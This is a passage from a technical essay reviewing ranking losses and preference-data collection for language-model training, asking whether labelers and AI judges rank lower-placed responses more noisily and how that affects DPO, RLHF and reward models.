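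The order of responses can change if the weights on some features shrink more than others. Suppose factual errors occur mainly in poor responses, so the reward model learns 70% of their true penalty, while tone varies mainly among good responses, so it learns 95% of the true bonus for a friendly tone. If the true penalty for an error is 1 point and the true bonus for a friendly tone is 0.8, a friendly response with an error should score 0.2 points below a plain, correct one. The reward model instead scores it 0.06 points higher, and best-of-n would pick the wrong response.

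Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it uses the sizes of the gaps. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, whose strength is $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference model writes A, B, C and D equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal policy writes D 7.8% of the time with the true rewards and 10.1% of the time with the all-pairs rewards. Lowering $\beta$ until the gap between A and B has its intended effect only reduces the 10.1% to 9.5%.

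Compression can also make risky behavior look better than it is. Suppose a model could learn either to admit when it is unsure, which always gives a response as good as B, or to guess, which gives a response like A on 47% of prompts and one like D on the rest. Guessing has a lower true average (0.94 vs. 1) but a higher average with the all-pairs rewards (0.79 vs. 0.74), because D's reward is too close to B's. Reinforcement learning would then encourage guessing.

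These effects are largest when the model still writes many poor responses, for instance early in training or on hard prompts. Some algorithms undo part of the compression. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, takes several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses are poor and the gaps between their rewards have shrunk by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage. In a group containing A, B, C and D, D's adjusted reward is −1.10 instead of −1.18, a small difference.

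All these figures come from one invented set of rewards and scales. Its scales fall faster than the Warsaw students' did, so the effects could be much smaller in practice.

### A ranking model with heavier weights at the top

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) applies ranking models from economics and marketing to language model training, in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. An annotator or a reward model picks the best $d$ of $K$ responses, in order. Engineers choose a formula for the probability of that selection, put DPO's implied rewards into it, and train the language model to make the recorded selections likely.

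Tang and Feng try two formulas. The first is the rank-ordered logit stopped at depth $d$, with a scale of 1 at every stage.

The second is a Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto \phi^{\,\text{distance from the central ranking}}$$

The dispersion $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more disagreement. Mallows models differ in how they measure distance. Tang and Feng use the reverse major index, which is based on pairs of adjacent responses in the observed ranking. If the central ranking reverses a pair, the distance grows by $K-i$, where $i$ is the position of the pair's upper response in the observed ranking. The table shows the result for three responses with central ranking ABC and $\phi = 0.5$.

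| Ranking | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38.1% |
| ACB | 1 | 19.0% |
| BCA | 1 | 19.0% |
| BAC | 2 | 9.5% |
| CAB | 2 | 9.5% |
| CBA | 3 | 4.8% |

Under this model, labelers order every pair equally reliably, wherever the pair sits in the ranking and however far apart its members are. Adding up the rows shows that A finishes above B in 67% of rankings, and the same is true of B above C and A above C. The model therefore does not make lower ranks noisier, even though ACB, which swaps the bottom two responses, is twice as likely as BAC, which swaps the top two.

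The totals are equal because BCA makes up for the rarity of BAC. A labeler who puts B first is twice as likely to put A last as to put it second. This pattern might fit someone with a particular objection to A, but it doesn't fit carelessness well.

To get a usable loss, Tang and Feng replace the yes-or-no check on each pair with a smooth logistic curve:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \phi(x)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{d-1} (K-i)\,\sigma\big(r_{(i+1)} - r_{(i)}\big) + \sum_{j=d+1}^{K} \sigma\big(r_{(j)} - r_{(d)}\big)\right]$$

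Here $r_{(i)}$ is the implied reward of the response in place $i$. The first sum compares neighbors within the ranked part, and the second compares the last ranked response with all the unranked ones. With five responses ranked in full, the comparisons between neighbors have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Tang and Feng describe this as giving more weight to higher ranks. The all-pairs loss distributes weight in the same way. The Mallows loss instead puts each stage's whole weight on one comparison, with the next response down, except at the last ranked place.

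The shape of the loss may do more to limit the effect of noise. The gradient of the ordinary logistic loss is largest for the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label. If the implied rewards are five points apart in the wrong order, the gradient is 99% of its maximum. The gradient of the Mallows loss is largest when the two rewards are equal, and in the same five-point case it is under 3% of its maximum. A label that the model strongly disagrees with therefore has almost no effect, at the top or the bottom of the ranking. This limits the harm from mistaken labels, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix the model's largest errors.

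The framework allows noise that varies by rank. It requires only that the probability of an answer depend on the prompt and the responses through their rewards, and that the likelihood be practical to maximize. A rank-ordered logit with a fixed scale for each stage meets both conditions, but Tang and Feng did not try one.

### How deep a ranking helped

In the main experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. Tang and Feng trained Llama on different depths of these rankings and tested it on two benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's, and Arena-Hard compares its answers to 500 technical prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4. The table gives win rates for the Mallows loss.

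| Ranking depth | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 (full ranking) | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

The unadjusted AlpacaEval win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the differences between depths could easily be due to chance. The length-adjusted rates have standard errors below 0.3, which makes the fall after depth two harder to attribute to chance. But those errors account for the choice of test questions and not for variation between training runs. On Arena-Hard, depth three did best, again by less than the margin of error.

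Tang and Feng suggest that responses get harder to order further down a ranking, so that ranking more of them adds noise and burdens annotators. Their experiment can't test this for people, because a reward model produced every ranking. A reward model doesn't get tired or lose interest in bad responses, though it may well misjudge two similar ones.

The Mallows loss also makes harm from the lower places hard to detect, since the third and fourth places have only 3 of the 10 units of weight. A depth test with the softmax loss, which gives each stage one full term, would be more informative. For that loss, Tang and Feng report only the first two depths with five responses. Adding second place brought no gain, as the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1% at depth one and 47.7% at depth two. They therefore see a benefit from richer feedback with the Mallows loss but not with the softmax loss.

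The ranking of methods also depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini judging Arena-Hard, the Mallows loss at depth two scored 37.2% and ordinary DPO scored 32.6%. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, they scored almost the same, at 25.8% and 25.9% respectively.

### Why more pairs made DPO worse

Tang and Feng also compared ordinary DPO, trained on the best and worst of the five responses, with DPO trained on "all pairs". They derived these pairs from the top two places only, which determine the order within seven of the ten possible pairs.

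Adding the extra pairs lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 41.2% to 33.0% and the win rate on UltraFeedback's own test prompts from 62.4% to 52.0%. The unadjusted AlpacaEval rate fell from 40.2% to 38.5%, which is within the margin of error. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5.

Tang and Feng's all-pairs result probably came from how the training used the pairs rather than from noise in second place. The model trained with the softmax loss at depth two used the same top-two rankings and won 47.7% on AlpacaEval before the length adjustment, well above either version of DPO. All-pairs training also took almost eight times as long, roughly as expected if the software processed each of the seven pairs as a separate example. Ouyang and colleagues saw their reward model overfit when they shuffled pairs in this way, and fixed it by keeping each prompt's pairs together. The same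 problem could explain Tang and Feng's result, so that result is weak evidence against InstructGPT's version of the loss.

Ordinary DPO had another advantage because it used only the pair with the widest gap in score for each prompt, which the reward model was less likely to misorder than a pair of responses with adjacent ranks.

### A depth that varies with the query

In *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) give unreliability as a reason to ignore lower ranks. They work on recommendation and product search, where a language model ranks a list of candidates, and argue that "tail items often lack precise feedback". Their loss is the Plackett-Luce form of DPO, but it keeps only the terms for ranks down to a chosen depth. Items below that depth still appear in the denominators.

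The method's new feature is a separate depth for each query. A search for "NVIDIA A40 GPU" has one obvious result, while "budget wireless headphones" has several good ones whose order matters. The method sets the depth to the number of candidates whose raw score from the reference model is above a threshold. Training starts with shallow queries and moves to deeper ones.

Cai and colleagues compared several fixed depths with the adaptive one on film recommendations, using lists of 20 candidates. They measured quality with NDCG, a standard ranking score that gives less credit to lower positions and has a maximum of 1.

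| Ranking depth | NDCG over the top 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.753 |
| 7 | 0.747 |
| 10 | 0.746 |
| Adaptive | 0.762 |

A moderate depth did best among the fixed ones, as in Tang and Feng's experiment, but the differences are too small to rely on. The share of lists with the right film in first place varied only from 53.7% to 55.8%. The published percentages imply a test set of 95 lists, so this is a difference of two lists. Each list consisted of the film that the user chose next and 19 random films, so the results can't show whether people rank their less preferred films more noisily.

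When Cai and colleagues removed the lower items from the denominators too, the score fell from 0.762 to 0.749. This supports the usual way of truncating a ranking, which keeps them there. The model apparently benefits from learning that those items lost, even without learning their order.

The adaptive depth resembles the latent-class models in which people can differ in how far they can rank, but Cai and colleagues set it by the language model's confidence in the candidates, not by evidence of human guessing. They acknowledge that the method is heuristic and that the depth may not be the best. Within the chosen depth, every place still has a scale of 1.

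### Weights are not noise estimates

Engineers can favor the top of a list because they care more about it or because they trust it more. Weighting the loss is enough for the first purpose, but the second also calls for a scale on the reward gap. Suppose C and D are 0.5 apart in reward and noisy labelers prefer C 56% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair alone estimates a gap of 0.25, whether the pair has a weight of 1 or 0.1. If the model multiplies the gap by a scale of 0.5, it estimates the correct gap of 0.5.

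Most losses that emphasize the top ranks do so because of what they optimize. Khalman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LiPO*, treat alignment as a ranking problem like those search engines solve. Their LiPO-λ loss weights each pair of responses by how much swapping them would change a ranking metric. Zhao, Wang and Yin, in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, build their training objective on the ranking metric NDCG.

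NDCG's usual discount divides the value of an item in place $i$ by $\log_2(1+i)$. If the items in each pair differ in value by the same amount, swapping first and second place changes the score about five times as much as swapping third and fourth. This makes sense for a search page, whose readers mostly look at the first few results. But the discount depends only on place, so it is the same whether labelers ordered the bottom items carefully or at random.

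*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (October 2026) presents a ranked loss with "rank-favored weights", which sound closer to a correction for noise. The paper's theorem assumes that the observed ranking matches the true order of the utilities, and guarantees, under certain conditions, that the learned rewards never contradict that ranking at any rank. If a labeler guessed the last four places, a loss with this property would preserve the guesses.

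### Noise that varies by prompt

Two methods do put a varying scale inside the formula, but it varies between prompts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, start from the observation that people agree more about some questions than others. Almost everyone accepts the same answer to "1 + 1 = ?", but not to a question about the best American city to live in. One version of their loss for a pair, with $w$ for the preferred response and $l$ for the other, is

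$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

The factor $-2\log\phi(x)$ scales the implied reward gap for prompt $x$, where $\phi(x)$ is the dispersion. For an implied reward gap of 1, a dispersion of 0.3 gives a predicted preference of 92%, and a dispersion of 0.9 gives 55%. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a dispersion of about 0.61 for every prompt.

Chen and colleagues estimate the dispersion from the entropy of the language model's next-word predictions, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, rather than from disagreement between people. If the model is nearly certain of each next word, the prompt gets a low dispersion. They checked this method against a known dispersion in a synthetic example, and Tang and Feng adopted it for their Mallows loss.

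The shortcut can fail in both directions. A model may have learned one stock answer to a political question on which people disagree sharply, so its entropy would be low. Its entropy would be high if it could word a correct answer in many ways, even though everyone would accept that answer.

Khorasani and colleagues learn the scale from preference data instead. Their annotators record which of two responses is better and how strongly they prefer it, and each level of strength corresponds to a margin $m$. In the main version, the loss for a prompt with noise $q$ is

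$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_w - r_l - m}{q}\right)$$

To estimate $q$, the researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. Each trial model supplies reward gaps for the group it was not trained on. A small network learns to predict $q$ from features of the prompt by comparing those gaps with the margins. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 across the training prompts. They then freeze this network and train the final model.

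A version that also corrects for response length beat ordinary DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800. A reward model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win. Because this version adds margins, a length correction and a learned scale, these win rates don't show how much the scale contributed.

Khorasani and colleagues do not equate their fitted scale with annotator noise. The scale may reflect an unclear or difficult task, but it also absorbs any other errors in the trial models. They prove that variation in response length alone can make the fitted scale differ.

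They also work out when the scale can be separated from the rewards, assuming the value inside the logistic function is known for every comparison. Without margins, the two can't be separated, because doubling all the rewards and the noise changes none of these values. Margins help only if they can't be written as differences between fixed scores for the responses. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce these margins, so the scale remains unknown. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no set of scores fits, and the three comparisons determine the scale.

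A single comparison is never enough to estimate a prompt's scale, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses. The scale is therefore predicted from features of the prompt instead of being estimated separately for each one.

Both methods use a single scale for all comparisons on the same prompt. Applied to a K-way ranking, they would lower the scale for an ambiguous prompt, making the whole ranking noisier, but the last two responses would still have the same scale as the first two. A scale that varied by rank could be estimated from more data, because every ranking of nine responses has an eighth stage, whereas most prompts appear only once.

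## Which responses are compared in RLHF, and has noise by rank been measured?

Many developers avoid most of the lower ranks by having a model score several responses to a prompt and training on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. This resembles a best-worst question, but it keeps only the comparison between the best and worst responses and drops their comparisons with the rest.

### Keeping only the extremes

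In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this method to train reward models. They first trained a preference model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset. For each new prompt, they generated 64 responses with a language model and used the preference model in a tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained a second reward model on equal numbers of human comparisons and these synthetic pairs.

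The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly. For the win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate judge compared its pick with an ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
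| Plus best against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The preference model labeled random pairs too unreliably to help. Including the worst response made a large difference. However, the best response is about twice as far from the worst as from a random response, and a wider gap makes any pair easier to label, so this difference doesn't show that the preference model identified the worst response as reliably as the best.

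Other researchers adopted the same selection rule for DPO at about the same time. A common variant uses UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. It pairs the highest-rated response with one of the other three at random.

Picking the best and worst of 64 responses determines the order within 125 of the 2,016 pairs. West-of-N trains on only one of those 125, the best against the worst. With four responses, it would train on one of five. The reward model therefore gets no training pairs showing that the middle responses belong between the extremes. Training only on best-against-worst pairs can also exaggerate gaps, as in the earlier example where a lead of 1 came out as 1.62.

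### High scores are partly luck

The highest-scoring response usually has above-average quality and a scoring error in its favor, while the opposite is usually true of the lowest-scoring response. The difference between their scores therefore overstates the difference in quality.

Suppose response quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then, on average, half of any gap in scores is error.

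| Responses scored | Average score gap, highest to lowest | Average true gap | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 64 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 99.9% |

Scoring more responses makes the order more reliable, but it also increases the overstatement from 0.8 points to 3.3. A loss that used the score gap to measure preference strength would contain the same error.

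West-of-N avoids part of the problem by discarding the scores and keeping only the order. But its labels always favor the higher-scoring response, though people would prefer the better of the two extreme responses only about 94% of the time if one point of quality equals one point of reward. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on such labels would keep widening the gap between the two rewards. Mixing in human comparisons, as Pace and colleagues did, limits this.

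Pace and colleagues also proved that if the preference model's predicted probability is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then as the number of responses grows, the chosen pair is correctly ordered with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. For errors of up to 0.1, this is at least 80%. The proof assumes that some pairs have a nearly certain preference and that the error limit holds for every response, including strange ones. Searching more responses makes it more likely that the search will find strange ones that the preference model overrates. They warn about this but saw no decline up to 64 responses.

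My calculation is also optimistic because it treats scoring errors as independent. If the scorer favors long answers, scoring more answers won't cancel the error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) similarly assumes that rewards and noise are normally distributed. In its experiments, reward models with similar accuracy differed widely in how much they misled the language models trained on them.

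### Wide gaps and close calls

Later work gives mixed support for choosing the widest gap. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a language model score eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9 and then trained with DPO on pairs chosen in different ways. They recommend a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points and high scores overall. Their rules for choosing pairs raised the average result on six benchmarks by 2.5 points.

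In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), choosing pairs at random raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 for a selection method named after UltraFeedback. On a benchmark for reward models, random pairs gained slightly less, 27.8 points compared with 28.7. So the best pairs for training a language model directly may not be the best for training a reward model.

Whether close calls are worth including also depends on who labels them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's choice between two nearly equal responses is the most informative about small differences in reward. A choice between responses 3.3 points apart provides only about 14% as much information, because the answer is almost certain in advance. But when a preference model labels a close call, the label mostly repeats the model's own errors. Pace and colleagues suggest this may be why discarding low-confidence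 pairs helped with their synthetic data. An earlier OpenAI project found that discarding such pairs hurt with human data, though the smaller dataset could also explain that result.

Wen and colleagues tested which parts of a ranking matter most for the final language model. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, treated each in turn as the true reward, and measured the others' accuracy on pairs drawn from different parts of the true ranking.

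Wen and colleagues found that accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted the outcome of best-of-n sampling. For PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, accuracy at telling good responses from middling ones was more predictive. They attribute the difference to PPO pushing the language model further toward high-reward responses.

This qualifies the earlier point that best-of-n is insensitive to compressed rewards at the bottom. If noisy labels cause the reward model to misorder poor and middling responses, best-of-n could perform worse. The experiment can't show whether real labels are noisier for those responses, because the researchers flipped labels at random.

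### Choosing which sets people should rank

Each human ranking costs money, so researchers have developed methods for choosing the most informative questions. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) start with many prompts, each with K responses, and choose which prompts to send to labelers.

They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If $z_{ijk}$ is the difference in features between responses $j$ and $k$ to prompt $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the share of questions spent on that prompt, their method maximizes

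$$\log\det\left(\sum_i \pi_i \sum_{j<k} z_{ijk}\,z_{ijk}^\top\right)$$

This favors prompts whose responses differ in ways the other prompts don't cover, and so reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights. The best design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ prompts for $d$ features, though the collection may contain thousands. With 36 features, that is 666 prompts.

The inner sum counts every pair equally, regardless of how the two responses would rank. If labelers ordered weak responses less reliably, the method would overvalue prompts whose useful differences are among those responses.

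Mukherjee and colleagues assume standard Plackett-Luce noise, with the same scale at every stage. They tested their method on Nectar, a public dataset, using five of the seven ranked answers to each question. They fitted a Plackett-Luce model to Nectar's rankings and simulated new rankings from it. With 150 rankings, their method matched what the best competing method achieved with 500. But the simulated labelers were as reliable at the bottom of the ranking as the model assumed, so the reduction in rankings needed could be smaller with real labelers.

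*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) also chooses which K responses to show from a larger pool. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 responses from 100, so its algorithm checks a random sample of up to 100,000 sets at each step. It too simulates answers with Plackett-Luce. In tests on two search datasets, it treats the recorded rankings as free of noise and finds that larger sets give better results. This is unsurprising, since a longer ranking without noise provides more correct pairs.

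They do say that K should be small because people can't give high-quality feedback on many choices. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on biases in judgment for this, which is not a study of rankings. Both papers cite Luce and Plackett for the model, but neither cites the survey research on noise in lower ranks, which is evidence against it.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) choose pairs instead of longer rankings. They argue that earlier methods waste questions on pairs whose rewards are uncertain but whose winner is already clear. If a reward gap is probably between 1 and 5, the first response almost certainly wins. A gap between −0.3 and 0.4 is known more precisely, but either response could be better, so their method selects that pair. This is nearly the opposite of West-of-N. Their method relies on the noise in close calls depending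 only on the reward gap, mainly through the logistic function.

### Longer rankings depend on their lower places

Under Plackett-Luce, much of the benefit of showing more responses comes from ranking beyond first place. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that larger sets don't reduce the number of questions needed to find a near-best item if people report only the winner, but can if people rank the top few.

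*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) says that its theoretical gain from longer rankings "might be an artifact" of the Plackett-Luce model. Its method fills a set with several copies each of two options, A and B. The model gives each copy a new random error, so one ranking provides several independent comparisons, but a person would notice the copies and treat them alike.

Noise in the lower ranks can reverse the choice of K. Suppose labelers have time to read 36 responses, all about equally good. The table gives the Fisher information about a small effect, in the same units as before. The last column uses scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 for rankings of four, and the scales estimated for Stockholm bus stops for rankings of nine.

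| Task | Same scale throughout | Falling scales |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pairs | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 9 rankings of four | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| 4 rankings of nine | 24.7 | 7.8 |

Rankings of nine are nearly three times as informative as pairs when noise is constant, but less informative than either pairs or rankings of four when scales fall. With falling scales, rankings of four are only slightly better than pairs.

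The calculation assumes that the first choice in every set is as reliable as a choice between two responses, and that labelers' time depends only on how much they read. The bus estimates may also exaggerate the noise, since normally distributed errors could produce much of the decline. In that case, a model that assumed normal errors would recover more information from long rankings. Measuring noise by rank would therefore help decide how many responses to show, as well as which loss to use.

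### When an AI judge ranks the set

An AI judge doesn't get tired, so longer rankings might suit it better. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested this in August 2026 with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked images from the robot's attempts by progress. The rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the robot.

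The researchers compared sets of three, four and five images. For each size, they trained with either the Plackett-Luce loss or the all-pairs loss. A third method used queries of two images. Each method used four queries in each of 182 training rounds, and the researchers ran it five times per task. The table gives the average final success rate.

| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
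|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| All pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| All pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| All pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Two images at a time | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The results varied so much between runs that the standard errors reached 22 points. The largest difference between the two losses was on the button task with five images, where the success rate was 26% with Plackett-Luce and 7% with all pairs. The p-value for this difference was 0.045 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either loss.

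Longer rankings had no clear advantage either, even though they used 12 to 20 images per round, compared with 8 for the pairwise method. The prompt may have added noise, because it required a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". Another pairwise method let the model report no meaningful difference, and succeeded on the drawer task 92% of the time. That method also asked the model to describe the images first, so the option to abstain may not explain its success rate.

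The choice of images had a larger effect than the choice of loss. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, choosing images from different stages of the task instead of at random raised success from 27% to 93%. That test had only three runs per method, but the improvement appeared in all three.

This setting would be good for measuring an AI judge's noise by rank, because the simulator gives the exact distance the drawer is open. Researchers could compare how often the judge correctly orders the top two images with how often it correctly orders the bottom two, for the same difference in drawer position. The published results include success rates and costs, but not accuracy by rank.

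### How often people repeat a judgment

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of how consistent labelers are with themselves. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

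They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 points even assuming all the judgments are independent.

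The overall figure is further from guessing than it may seem, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who declared ties at that rate but otherwise chose at random would pick the same side again about 41% of the time.

The researchers responded by testing their models only on clear preferences. This is similar to truncating a ranking, except that they chose what to drop based on each person's stated strength of preference. An AI judge agreed with these clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, even when it had the users' personal information.

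These figures can't show whether lower ranks are noisier, because every participant saw just two answers at a time. Nobody had to order two weak answers after ordering seven better ones. The figures also don't separate small reward gaps from extra noise, since people should repeat slight preferences less often even if the noise is constant. The agreement rates for InstructGPT's labelers have the same limitation.

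### What a study of noise by rank would need

None of the studies discussed here reports agreement or repeat consistency for each place in a ranking of model responses, whether by people or by AI judges. Such a study may exist.

A table of consistency by rank could mislead because the quality gaps between neighboring answers also vary by rank. If the quality of seven answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best is on average 0.59 ahead of the second and the sixth is 0.59 ahead of the last, but the third is only 0.35 ahead of the fourth. A judge who is equally noisy at every rank would therefore repeat the order at both ends more often than in the middle. The repeat test described earlier avoids this problem by comparing pairs with similar reward gaps, which researchers could estimate from other judgments.

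The study would also have to be much larger than 75 pairs. If two responses are one point apart, a labeler who judges them twice will give the same answer about 61% of the time at a scale of 1 and 53% of the time at a scale of 0.5. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 650 repeated pairs from each end of the ranking, and more if many came from the same labelers.

Researchers could use existing datasets to measure noise by rank in AI judges. Nectar contains 183,000 questions, each with seven answers ranked by GPT-4. Researchers could have a judge rank the same answers several times, shuffling them each time so that it can't repeat its earlier output, and count the reversals at each rank. UltraFeedback has four rated responses per prompt and would allow a smaller version, although equal ratings leave some responses tied.

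Public human data are less suitable. Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries contain only pairs. TREC Deep Learning and BEIR-COVID, the two search datasets that Thekumparampil and colleagues used, have rankings of 100 passages per question. But those rankings are by relevance to a search query, and with only one ranking per list, we can't tell how consistently anyone would repeat it. A direct test on people would therefore need new data.
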